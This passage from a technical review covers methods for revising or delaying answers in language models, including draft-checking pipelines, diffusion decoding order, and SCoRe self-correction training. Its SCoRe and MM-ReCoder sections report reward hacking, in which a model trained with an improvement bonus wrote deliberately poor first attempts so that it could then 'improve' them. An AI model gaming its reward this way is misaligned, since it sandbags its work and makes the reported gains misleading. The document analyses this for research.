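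Every draft in the main experiment was wrong, so the drops in accuracy do not show how a real pipeline would perform overall. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy. Another test repeatedly fed GPT-OSS-20B its own previous answer, right or wrong. Its accuracy gradually declined, whereas a majority vote over independent answers kept improving. Huang and colleagues had found a similar result in older models. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that failed branches within one long chain of thought may have a similar effect, which would also limit budget forcing.

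They tried two ways of cleaning up the draft before the model used it. In the first, the model revised the draft. In the second, it wrote a general strategy without using the draft, then kept only the draft steps that seemed correct and useful under that strategy. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 132 selected questions from GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check it | Wrong draft, not told to check it | Draft revised first | Draft filtered first |
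|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 16.9 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 49.4 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6 | 35.3 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 34.2 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 27.1 | 18.8 | 25.2 | 45.3 |

Filtering worked far better than revising, probably because the strategy came from a fresh start, much like the hidden draft in Chain-of-Verification. But on these questions it averaged 54.4%, about the same as the 54.8% reached with no draft, which took less than half the compute. Filtering is worthwhile only if it also preserves what is useful in good drafts, which this comparison doesn't measure. The instruction to check the draft had no consistent benefit either, raising accuracy in 8 of 18 comparisons across three tests and lowering it in 10.

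Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to solve the problem from scratch after finding an error in the draft. With a wrong draft in the context, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but on AIME 2025 it rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. Both final scores were below the roughly 52% that the original model scored without a draft. The fine-tuned model also made less use of correct drafts.

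### Revising before the draft is complete

A decoder could instead correct a problem while the text is still short. *Reflection-Window Decoding* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token can be A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and gets a sequence with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while starting with B would have given 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

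The low probability after A is a warning sign. Tang and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that when a greedy sequence falls behind the best one of the same length, the next token's probability is below a certain bound. A low probability does not prove that the sequence has fallen behind, because a model can also be uncertain when there are several good ways to continue.

Their decoder uses this as a trigger for revision. It tracks the entropy of each token choice, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If the entropy exceeds 0.5 for four tokens in a row, the decoder discards those four and replaces them using beam search, which follows several candidate sequences at once and keeps the most probable one. With Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder rewrote between 3.5% and 5.5% of the tokens on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

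The accuracy gains were small. With Phi-3-Medium on MMLU, greedy decoding scored 78.14%, the new method 78.15% and full beam search 76.44%. Compared with random sampling, the method gained 0.64 to 2.76 points on four models. The largest gain was with Phi-3-Medium, but the resulting score of 74.73% was still below greedy decoding. On open-ended conversations judged by GPT-4o, the method had a win rate of 66.7% against greedy decoding, compared with 46.3% for beam search.

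The method is also poorly suited to premature closure. Beam search looks for probable text, and its lower score on MMLU shows that more probable text is not always more correct. The trigger requires uncertainty, but a model that has closed prematurely may give its answer a high probability. If it gives a wrong answer 90% probability and the right one 10%, the entropy is below 0.5 and the trigger does not fire. Even when it does fire, the decoder can change only the last four tokens, and the mistaken step may be hundreds of tokens back.

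### Repairing only the final answer

A system can also keep the whole chain of thought and reduce its influence on the answer. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, do this for models that answer questions about images. Such a model can still use the image when it writes its answer, even if its reasoning no longer matches what the image shows.

To measure when wrong answers formed, they first took multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly and scored every option after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. They counted an error as a premature commitment if the model's final, wrong answer ranked first by the midpoint and stayed first at every later checkpoint. On average over five sets of questions, 33.8% of errors met this definition.

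The definition behind this figure uses only the ranking, so a wrong option can count as settled with a tiny lead. On average, the correct option led by 0.285 to 0.268 before any reasoning, and the wrong one led by 0.285 to 0.266 after a quarter of it. Pan and colleagues give no matching figure for correct answers. If a third of those had also settled by the midpoint, early commitment would not distinguish errors from successes. Two thirds of the errors settled after the midpoint, so preventing early commitment would not have addressed them directly.

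To test whether the image still supported the right answer, they replaced it with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and measured how far each option's score fell. By the end of the reasoning, the original image added 0.074 to the correct option's score and 0.015 to the wrong one's. The model still ranked the wrong option first because its written reasoning supported that option.

The repair changes the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model first writes its answer normally. The method then finds the text tied to that answer, including the last piece of reasoning, and the quarter of image patches most specific to the question. When the model writes the answer again, the method moves some attention from that text to those patches in the last two thirds of the model's layers. It moves 60% of the attention on the text, up to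 a maximum of 20% of the total attention.

Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the repair corrected 7 to 18% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1 to 3% of the right ones wrong. In one comparison, the full method gained 3.2 points, while asking for the answer again gained 0.4. Moving the attention to random patches also gained only 0.4, so the choice of patches matters. On TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning, the method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 41.7% with about 1.3 times the computation. Woodpecker, which revises the finished response, reached 39.5%.

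Most errors remained, including more than nine in ten on TreeBench. The repair can't help if the image lacks the evidence or the mistake has another cause, and developers can apply it only to models whose attention they can change.

### When the checker is wrong

A checker can also reject a good draft, so the reviser has to judge the criticism as well as the answer. Ekekezie (2026) isolated this decision in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, using the ambiguous word "previous". In one example, a patient's record lists 15 mg under "Previous Dose" and 20 mg as the current dose. An assistant proposes 25 mg and must name the previous dose to return to if side effects occur. The right answer is 20 mg, because that is the dose in use before the proposed change.

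Each of the ten examples had three versions. In one, the draft named the right value and the checker wrongly called it an error. In the other two, the draft was wrong and the checker correctly said so, but only one included a clear explanation. Ekekezie wrote the drafts and criticisms in advance with the help of Claude models. The model under test only had to decide whether the checker's assessment was correct, and did not revise the draft.

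The main score averages accuracy on good and bad drafts, so a model that always sided with the checker would score 0.5. GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored 0.156 because it generally followed the field label, accepting every mistaken criticism and rejecting most of the valid ones. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 0.942. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at its low setting for about 5% of the cost, so the choice of model mattered as much as the amount of reasoning.

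The errors resemble those in *Contextual Drag*, where a model could reject a draft and still follow it. When the checker was right but gave no clear explanation, the models wrongly rejected its criticism 895 times. In 61% of these cases, their stated reasons mentioned the correct reading of "previous", but the models nearly always followed the label instead. Some of these rejections may have been fair objections to the checker's argument, which contradicted itself in nine of the ten examples.

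High scores are also hard to interpret. The correct value always appeared in the field labelled "Current", so a model could score 1.0 by matching the draft against that field, without reasoning about time. The test shows that a reviser can fail badly at this decision, but it has only ten examples and one ambiguous word, which is too little to estimate how often such failures would happen in practice.

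### Separating the proposal from the authorisation

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, June 2026) describes the same gap in fact-checking between noticing a problem and acting on it. The models read a claim with evidence and choose among "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "insufficient". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people, with a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the dataset's label was "conflicting".

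On 150 claims labelled "conflicting", the panel chose a side in 18.7% of cases, and four newer models tested individually did so in 21 to 48%. The prompt had explained the label in detail and given three examples. With a neutral prompt, the newer models chose a side in 59 to 64% of cases. Searching for more evidence would not help, because the model already had both sides in its context.

Xu then gave each model the same claim and evidence in a new context and asked only whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed Xu's reliability checks for this test. A question asked afterwards can't prove that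 a model was using its knowledge of the conflict when it gave its verdict, but that knowledge was evidently available.

Xu proposes that one component produce a verdict and another decide whether the system may issue it. The second component can return "no commitment", which withholds the proposed verdict and is not itself a fifth verdict about the claim. The developer then decides whether to search again, ask a person or wait.

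In a simple version, the panel proposes a verdict, and a separate model splits the claim into parts and labels the evidence for each. If the panel has chosen a side but the evidence on any part is mixed, the controller changes the verdict to "conflicting". If the panel's average confidence is below a threshold, the controller returns "no commitment". The table shows the results on 285 claims as percentages.

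| System | Claims on which it chose a side | Wrong among those | Conflicting claims on which it chose a side | One-sided claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 39.6 | 31.0 | 18.7 | 78.0 |
| Confidence threshold of 0.90 only | 28.8 | 20.7 | 10.7 | 65.0 |
| Evidence check and threshold of 0.85 | 28.1 | 20.0 | 8.7 | 64.0 |
| Evidence check and threshold of 0.90 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 56.0 |

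The controller reduced errors mainly by withholding more verdicts, including many correct ones. When the two methods gave verdicts about equally often, adding the evidence check lowered the error rate by less than one point, and the confidence interval included zero. Xu presents the controller as an illustration of the principle, not as a solution.

Confidence was a weak guide because the panel was almost as confident when it wrongly chose a side (0.90 on average) as when it chose correctly (0.93). In 13 of 27 wrongly decided conflicts, one of the three models had declined to choose a side, but the other two outvoted it. A rule that let any model's "conflicting" verdict block the panel from choosing a side lowered the rate on conflicting claims from 18.7% to 10.0%, without a separate evidence check. It also reduced correct judgements on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

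## Delaying the answer in diffusion language models

The models in the previous sections write from left to right, so the text of a response appears in the order it was generated. Diffusion language models can fix the final answer while the reasoning above it is still blank, and the finished text doesn't show which came first.

### How a masked diffusion model writes

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank (masked) positions, often 256 or 512 of them, and fills it in over many steps:

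1. The model reads the question and the partly filled row, and predicts a token for every blank at once.
2. The decoder takes the probability of the most likely token at each blank as its confidence there.
3. It commits the tokens with the highest confidence. One common rule commits every token with a probability of at least 0.9, or the single most probable one if none reaches 0.9.
4. The committed tokens become part of the input, and the process repeats until no blanks remain.

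Standard decoders never change a token once they have committed it. Most split the row into blocks and complete each block before opening the next, which keeps the order roughly left to right (Tsou, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *TeCoP*). If the whole row is one block, the decoder can commit the answer at any time.

*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) recorded this on a GSM8K problem. The problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The table shows a shortened version of the response, with underscores for blanks.

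| Steps completed | Working | Last line |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | add the _ of blue _ _ the _ of white _ _ _ | _ |
| About 50% | 2 bolts of blue, half as much white, _ _ _ 3 bolts | The answer is 3 |
| 100% | 2 bolts of blue, half as much white, 2 / 2 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 bolts | The answer is 3 |

The model filled in the answer, 3, before it wrote the division. It didn't necessarily guess, because each step runs the whole network over the question and may work out a short sum without writing it down. But the 3 was already in the model's input when it wrote the division. If the model had committed to a wrong answer, such as 4, correct working could no longer have changed it. An output format that puts the answer field before the reasoning causes the same problem, but there the reader can see that the answer came first.

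### Delaying only the answer

In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how often three diffusion models commit to an answer before much of their reasoning. LLaDA-8B was trained as a diffusion model from scratch, LLaDA-1.5 is a version of it with further training on preferences, and Dream-7B was adapted from a left-to-right model. They call a response answer-first if the model commits to the answer before the median token of the reasoning displayed above it. On MATH-500, with 512 positions that were not divided into blocks, 74% of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first. The model typically committed to the answer after 23% of the steps and to the median reasoning token after 50%.

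They then allowed the decoder to commit tokens only within 16 positions of the leftmost blank, which they call the frontier. The table shows how much of the reasoning was filled in after the answer without this restriction, and how many percentage points of accuracy the restriction added.

| Positions | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80% after, +9.3 | 84% after, +13.0 | 2% after, +3.2 |
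| 512 | 77% after, +8.1 | 80% after, +6.9 | 2% after, +2.4 |
| 1,024 | 2% after, +0.4 | 6% after, +4.9 | 1% after, +5.3 |

With more positions available, the two LLaDA models wrote most of their reasoning before the answer, and the restriction helped less. Dream-7B rarely answered first on this test, so its gains need another explanation. At 1,024 positions, 54 of its unrestricted responses filled every position, and all 54 were wrong. Excluding such responses reduces its gains to between 1.0 and 2.3 points, none clearly different from zero.

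On GSM8K, asking LLaDA-8B to think step by step raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. With the restriction, accuracy was about the same without the instruction (82.5%) as with it (83.2%). Without the instruction, the restriction corrected 59.5% of the errors in answer-first responses and 16.4% of the other errors. This suggests that the early answer caused some of the errors, but the restriction also changed the order in which the model decoded the rest of the response.

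Yeom and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that delayed a single token. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Each response had 280 blanks for reasoning and one for the answer letter. In one condition, the decoder could not fill the answer blank until step 140, about halfway through. In the control condition, it instead had to wait until step 140 to fill a reasoning blank that it would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer. The table gives percentages of questions, and its last two columns compare delaying the answer with no delay.

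| Model | Correct, no delay | Correct, reasoning token delayed | Correct, answer delayed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 | 18.0 | 3.6 |

Delaying the answer gave higher accuracy than delaying a reasoning token, by 2.5 points on LLaDA-8B, 2.2 on LLaDA-1.5 and 13.9 on Dream-7B. The LLaDA effects are small. LLaDA-8B answered 25 questions correctly only when the answer was delayed, and 9 only when the reasoning token was delayed. The counts were 28 and 14 for LLaDA-1.5, and 113 and 24 for Dream-7B. The Dream-7B difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

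The experiment shows that committing to an answer early lowers accuracy when the response has a fixed answer slot, but the slot itself made the models answer sooner. Dream-7B committed to its answer after 0.7% of the steps in this experiment and after 42% in its ordinary MATH-500 responses. Yeom and colleagues therefore warn against applying the effect sizes to free-form text. They also cannot explain why Dream-7B did so badly on these questions without the delay, since it always gave a valid letter and did better than LLaDA-8B on MATH-500. The answer may matter only because it is an influential token, and the control did not test whether delaying another influential token would help as much.

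A later answer is not always better. Varying the width of the permitted zone from 1 to 128 positions changed the timing of the answer, but accuracy showed no steady trend. On two sets of programming tasks, the restriction made no measurable difference, perhaps because a function has no short answer that the decoder could commit separately from the rest.

### Early answers near the end of a short window

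The size of the window can trigger an early answer. *HiLo-RD* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K with windows of 512 and 1,024 positions, without blocks. The longer window raised accuracy from 68.8% to 79.6%, yet the average response fell from 363 tokens to 278. A lack of room therefore probably didn't cause most of the errors in the short window. In one example, the model committed to the wrong answer, 20, early in decoding with the short window, but reached the correct answer, 30, near the end with the long one.

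The researchers studied 155 cases that the model got wrong with 512 positions and right with 1,024. In the shorter window, the model committed part of the answer near the end before it had filled in the reasoning. In a separate check on 20 cases, the model gave the first such token an average probability of 46.3% just before committing it. Adding 512 visible blanks to the end of the same half-finished response reduced that probability to 0.25%, while adding padding that the model could not see left it at 46.2%. The model apparently tends to place its answer at the end of the visible window.

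To test whether the timing mattered, Li, Yu and colleagues restarted decoding just before that first commitment, with the same 512-position window. For 10% of the remaining steps, they stopped the decoder from filling any position in the last tenth of the original response. This recovered the right answer in 67 of the 155 cases (43.2%). A control disturbed the order at the same steps by excluding whichever position the decoder was about to fill, and recovered 47 (30.3%). The difference was 12.9 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 18.7).

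All 155 cases had failed in the short window and succeeded in the long one, so almost any change to the order could correct some of them, as the control's 30% suggests. The test also included no initially correct responses, so it can't show how many correct answers a delay would spoil.

The proposed mechanism is that the early answer steers the reasoning that the model fills in later. After the model first committed to text near the end of the response, attention from unfinished positions to that part rose by 1.9 percentage points on average, and by 4.2 points after 32 more steps. But when the researchers temporarily blocked this attention in 20 cases, one response became right and another became wrong. The wrong answer stayed in place throughout this test, so better reasoning could not have replaced it. The evidence that delaying the answer helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for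 this mechanism.

Their training method, HiLo-RD, teaches the model to work in the short window as it does in the long one:

1. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, answers a question with 1,024 positions. The researchers keep the run only if the final answer is correct.
2. They save up to eight half-finished states from the run and cut each down to its first 512 positions.
3. The student, which starts as an identical copy, reads the shortened state.
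4. Training adjusts the student so that its internal activations match the teacher's.

For each saved state, the training loss is

ℓ = (1 / *dn*) × Σⱼ ‖*h*ⱼ(student) − *h*ⱼ(teacher)‖²

where *h*ⱼ is the vector of final activations at position *j*, *d* is its length, and the sum runs over the *n* positions that the teacher has committed, including those it commits in the current step. The decoder derives both the tokens and their confidence from these activations, so matching them can change what the model writes and when it commits it.

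The table shows percentage accuracy in the short window. The researchers trained the models only on mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests.

| Test | No extra training | Best of four other training methods | HiLo-RD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| MATH-500 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 32.4 |
| HumanEval | 45.7 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| MBPP | 38.6 | 38.4 | 41.4 |

On GSM8K, HiLo-RD closed most of the accuracy gap between the short and long windows, and the average response shrank to 271 tokens. In a separate run on only 1,000 training questions, the researchers repeated the procedure for three rounds, using each trained model as the next teacher. Accuracy in the short window rose to 74.4%, then 76.2%, then 78.1%. These results fit the idea that the model learned to delay its answer, but accuracy and length alone don't establish it.

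Using the longer window is a serious alternative. The untrained model scored 79.6% with it, slightly more than HiLo-RD scored in the short window. It also took no longer per question (66 seconds against 72), because the decoder stopped once the response was complete. The timings came partly from different servers, so the time comparison is rough.

### An end token that comes too early

A decoder can also be too quick to commit the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a response stops. In training, the positions after this token usually contain more copies of it as padding, so a model often predicts it for distant blanks. If the decoder commits an end token at position 40 when the leftmost blank is at position 12, the rest of the reasoning and the answer have to fit into 28 positions. This cuts the reasoning short much as a maximum thinking budget does, although it fixes the length of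 the response rather than the answer.

Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, traced every commitment in four models. Under the rule with the 0.9 threshold, they found that the worst end tokens came from the fallback used when no token reaches the threshold. On GSM8K, responses from the 3-billion-parameter Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion model with an early end token from the fallback were correct 48% of the time in a 128-position window and 26% in a 256-position one. When the decoder could place an end token only at the leftmost blank, the model solved 85% and 89% of the same problems, respectively. In the 256-position window, 139 responses had an end token within four positions of the leftmost blank, and only 1% of those were correct.

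End tokens that had passed the 0.9 threshold did much less harm, lowering accuracy by 3 to 14 points. The remedy also works much better on some models than on others. The table gives the percentage of all GSM8K questions answered correctly under three rules for where the decoder may commit tokens. The two LLaDA-8B rows use different prompts.

| Model and window | Anywhere | End token only at the frontier | Every token only at the frontier |
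|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3B, 128 | 79.1 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Nemotron 3B, 256 | 54.5 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| LLaDA-8B, 256 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 71.6 |
| LLaDA-8B, 256 | 35.5 | 57.4 | 82.3 |
| Fast-dLLM v2, 128 | 79.4 | 79.5 | 85.4 |

Holding back the end token recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy for Nemotron, only part of it for LLaDA-8B, and none for Fast-dLLM v2. The latter two models also lost accuracy by committing ordinary words and numbers too early. On GSM8K, committing one token per step instead of several did not help, so the loss comes from the order in which tokens are committed. The strictest rule can still commit several tokens at once if they form an unbroken run from the leftmost blank. In all 34 settings compared, it produced at least 92% as many tokens per step as the unrestricted decoder.

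Makarov and colleagues also reran failed responses with one step changed. They made the decoder commit only at the frontier at the step where the response first departed from a successful, strictly left-to-right version. In five comparisons on two models, this repaired 7 to 39 points more failures than the same change at a similar earlier step. A single early commitment can thus ruin a response. However, the largest losses occurred in windows much wider than the 32 positions used to train Nemotron and Fast-dLLM v2. With a 32-position window, Nemotron 3B scored 87.6% under the unrestricted rule. The tasks also had a natural left-to-right order, unlike Sudoku.

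### Prophet: stopping once the answer settles

Li, Zhou and colleagues draw the opposite practical conclusion from early answers. If the model already has the right answer halfway through, the remaining steps waste time. Their method, Prophet, computes the difference between the scores (logits) of the two most likely tokens at each position reserved for the answer, then averages these differences. Once the average passes a threshold, the decoder fills all remaining blanks in a single step.

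The threshold falls as decoding proceeds. On GSM8K, it is 8.0 in the first third of the steps, 5.0 in the second and 3.5 in the last. For a single token, these gaps make the top choice about 3,000, 150 and 33 times as probable as the runner-up, so Prophet stops early only when the model is nearly certain.

Prophet mostly preserved accuracy. On GSM8K, LLaDA-8B scored 77.9% with Prophet after an average of 160 steps, compared with 77.1% after all 256. Dream-7B scored 75.2% with Prophet and 75.3% without it. On Sudoku, Dream-7B used 3.4 times fewer steps with no loss in accuracy. The largest drop in accuracy among 24 comparisons was 3.3 points, for LLaDA-8B on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

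The paper's best-known figures look stronger than these results: up to 97% of GSM8K questions and 99% of MMLU questions can be decoded correctly after half the steps. Both percentages count only responses that ended up correct and come from a decoder that fills blanks in random order. With the usual rule of committing confident tokens first, the right answer had appeared by the halfway point in 24.2% of the GSM8K responses, or 75.8% when the prompt included the cue "Answer:". An answer is also counted as soon as it first becomes the top prediction, even though that prediction could still change.

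### How often the early answer is right

Judging whether it is safe to stop early requires knowing how many early answers are wrong, as well as the share of correct responses whose answer appeared early. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 60 of those answers settle early. If 15 of the 20 wrong answers also settle early, a fifth of all early answers are wrong. If only one does, fewer than 2% are. Stopping early is reasonable in the second case, but in the first, a delay might correct some of the errors.

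The four-option experiment gives a rough measure of the effect of delaying the answer, because the models nearly always committed to their answers early. Those early answers were right about 87% of the time for the two LLaDA models and 55% for Dream-7B, which gained far more from the delay. Depending on the model, the delay corrected 34 to 40% of the wrong answers and made 1 to 7% of the right ones wrong. If these rates held at other levels of accuracy, delaying the answer would help LLaDA-8B as long as fewer than about 96% of its early answers were right, and Dream-7B as long as fewer than about 86% were.

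In left-to-right models, early answers are common on easy questions and often correct. Yeom and colleagues found that LLaDA-8B, when it could commit tokens at any position, gave early answers more often on harder questions. Answer-first responses rose from 36% on the easiest MATH-500 level to 92% on the hardest, where an early answer is least likely to be right.

Prophet avoids much of this risk. Its GSM8K tests used blocks of 32 positions, so unless Prophet stopped decoding early, the decoder could not commit an answer in the last block until it had completed the reasoning in the earlier ones. Until then, the answer was a prediction that could still change. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that wrong answers usually kept changing until the last fifth of the steps, so few would have passed the threshold early. A decoder without blocks could have made the same unstable answer permanent the first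 time its confidence was high enough.

Tsou and colleagues' decoder makes this distinction explicit. It uses fairly confident predictions as temporary context for other blanks, but commits them only if they reach a higher confidence or stay the same over several steps. The average accuracy of its faster version, which reuses earlier computations, stayed within one percentage point of the original decoder's. A model can therefore use an early answer while it reasons, as long as the decoder can still replace it.

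## Training a second attempt: SCoRe and DeepSeekMath-V2

A left-to-right model can also revise its first answer in a second attempt. Prompting it to do so often fails because errors in the draft carry over into the revision. Developers have therefore tried to train models to revise, but it is difficult to reward revision without teaching the model to repeat its first answer or to make that answer worse so that it can improve on it.

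### Why examples of correction teach little

The obvious approach is to fine-tune the model on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). After the model answered a problem from MATH, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. They used the same wording whether the first answer was right or wrong.

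The SCoRe paper compares two kinds of training examples. STaR keeps the model's own two-attempt responses in which it corrected a mistake. Pair-SFT follows a wrong response with a separately sampled correct one. The paper also tests adding examples in which both attempts were correct. The table gives percentages of problems.

| Training examples | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
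|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every first attempt in the plain STaR examples is wrong, so the model learns to change answers but not when to keep them. The right-to-right examples help the model keep correct answers, but they also teach it to repeat its first answer even when it is wrong. In the last row, the second attempt never corrected a wrong answer or made a correct one wrong.

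The examples also contain the wrong errors, because they come from the model before training and its mistakes change as it learns. During fine-tuning, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts and worse at correcting its new ones. In a programming test, Pair-SFT raised the success rate at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. When the same model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Kumar told VentureBeat that such a model may be able to fix the base model's mistakes but not detect its own.

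Reinforcement learning removes this mismatch, because the model always revises attempts it has just written, but it doesn't stop the model from repeating its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. On the training questions, a model gets the same reward for answering correctly at once and repeating the answer as it does for correcting a mistake.

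### SCoRe's two stages

Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), first separates the two attempts and then trains them together.

In Stage I, only the second attempt earns a reward for being correct, and the model pays a penalty if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model:

reward = *r*₂ − β × KL(first attempt)

Here *r*₂ is 1 if the second attempt is correct and 0 if not. KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from their original values, and β was 0.1 for mathematics. Since the first attempts have to stay about as good as before, the model can raise its reward only by writing better second attempts.

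Stage II rewards both attempts. The first receives *r*₁, which is 1 or 0 in the same way. The second receives *r*₂ plus a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), with α = 10. Both are also subject to a much weaker KL penalty. The table omits this penalty.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the first | Bonus | Reward for the second, with bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
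| Wrong | Right | 0 | +10 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 | −9 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

### Whether the bonus pays for a bad first attempt

If SCoRe trained on the summed rewards, a model that can solve a problem would score higher by getting it wrong first and then correcting it, for 11 points instead of 2. SCoRe avoids this by crediting the tokens of the first attempt only for *r*₁, so a correct first attempt is always worth more than a wrong one. The bonus affects only the tokens of the second attempt, when the first is already fixed.

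This also changes what the bonus does. The second attempt's reward is 11*r*₂ − 10*r*₁. For a given first attempt, the term −10*r*₁ is the same for every revision, so on average it doesn't affect which revisions training favours. A correct second attempt earns 11 points more than a wrong one, whether the first attempt was wrong (11 against 0) or right (1 against −10). The bonus therefore adds weight to getting the second attempt right more than it rewards improvement.

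The protection depends on the discount factor γ, the share of the second attempt's reward that training also credits to the first. SCoRe sets it to 0. With a positive γ, the first attempt would earn γ(1 + α) if it were wrong and the second right, and 1 + γ if both were right. Failing the first attempt on purpose would therefore earn more when γα exceeds 1, which for α = 10 means any γ above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8, but with α = 1, so two right attempts still earned more (1.8 against 1.6). That model did not fail on purpose, but it stopped correcting itself.

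The same weights produce both attempts, so training the second could still damage the first. There is little sign that it did. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on MATH and fell from 53.7% to 52.4% on HumanEval, a drop of two problems out of 164.

The exploit does appear when both attempts share one reward. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that reproduces a chart, then revise it using the resulting picture or error message. In one version, GRPO gave a single reward to the whole two-attempt response, including a bonus of just 0.1 if the second attempt scored higher. The table compares training methods, with chart quality scored from 0 to 100.

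| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Charts improved (%) | Code repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the second attempt only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 46.9 |
| The same, plus the bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 0.3 |
| The same, plus the bonus and half credit for the first attempt | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2 | 55.6 |
| Shared first attempt | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Shared first attempt, then reward for the second attempt only | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1 | 21.6 |

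With the bonus, the model learned to write very poor first attempts. Only 64.5% of them ran, compared with 91.8% without the bonus. It then improved 87.5% of its charts on the second attempt, but the final quality hardly changed. Reporting only the improvement between attempts would have made this look like a large success. Giving half credit for the first attempt stopped the model from making it poor on purpose, but the model went back to repeating its code.

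Training worked better when the revisions shared a first attempt. The model writes one first attempt and then several revisions of it, and training compares only the revisions. They all have the same starting point, so none can gain from a worse one.

Other groups also reward each attempt separately or penalise repetition. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), on competitive programming, describes rounds of writing, checking and refining in which each turn earns only its own reward. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a milder incentive than SCoRe's bonus. A second attempt that is still wrong earns 0.1 if its answer differs from the first and nothing otherwise. *ManimCode* (2026), which trains a model to revise code for educational animations, gives near-duplicate revisions zero reward. Penalising repetition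 makes the model change something, though not necessarily the part that is wrong.

### SCoRe's results

The results are from 2024 and are for models that are now old, Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro for programming. The table gives percentages of problems.

| Test and model | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
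| MATH, original model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

The abstract reports a 15.6% improvement in self-correction on MATH, which is the difference between a gain of 4.4 points and a loss of 11.2. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, since the share of problems that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2 points. SCoRe still left about 85% of its wrong first attempts uncorrected. But on HumanEval, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

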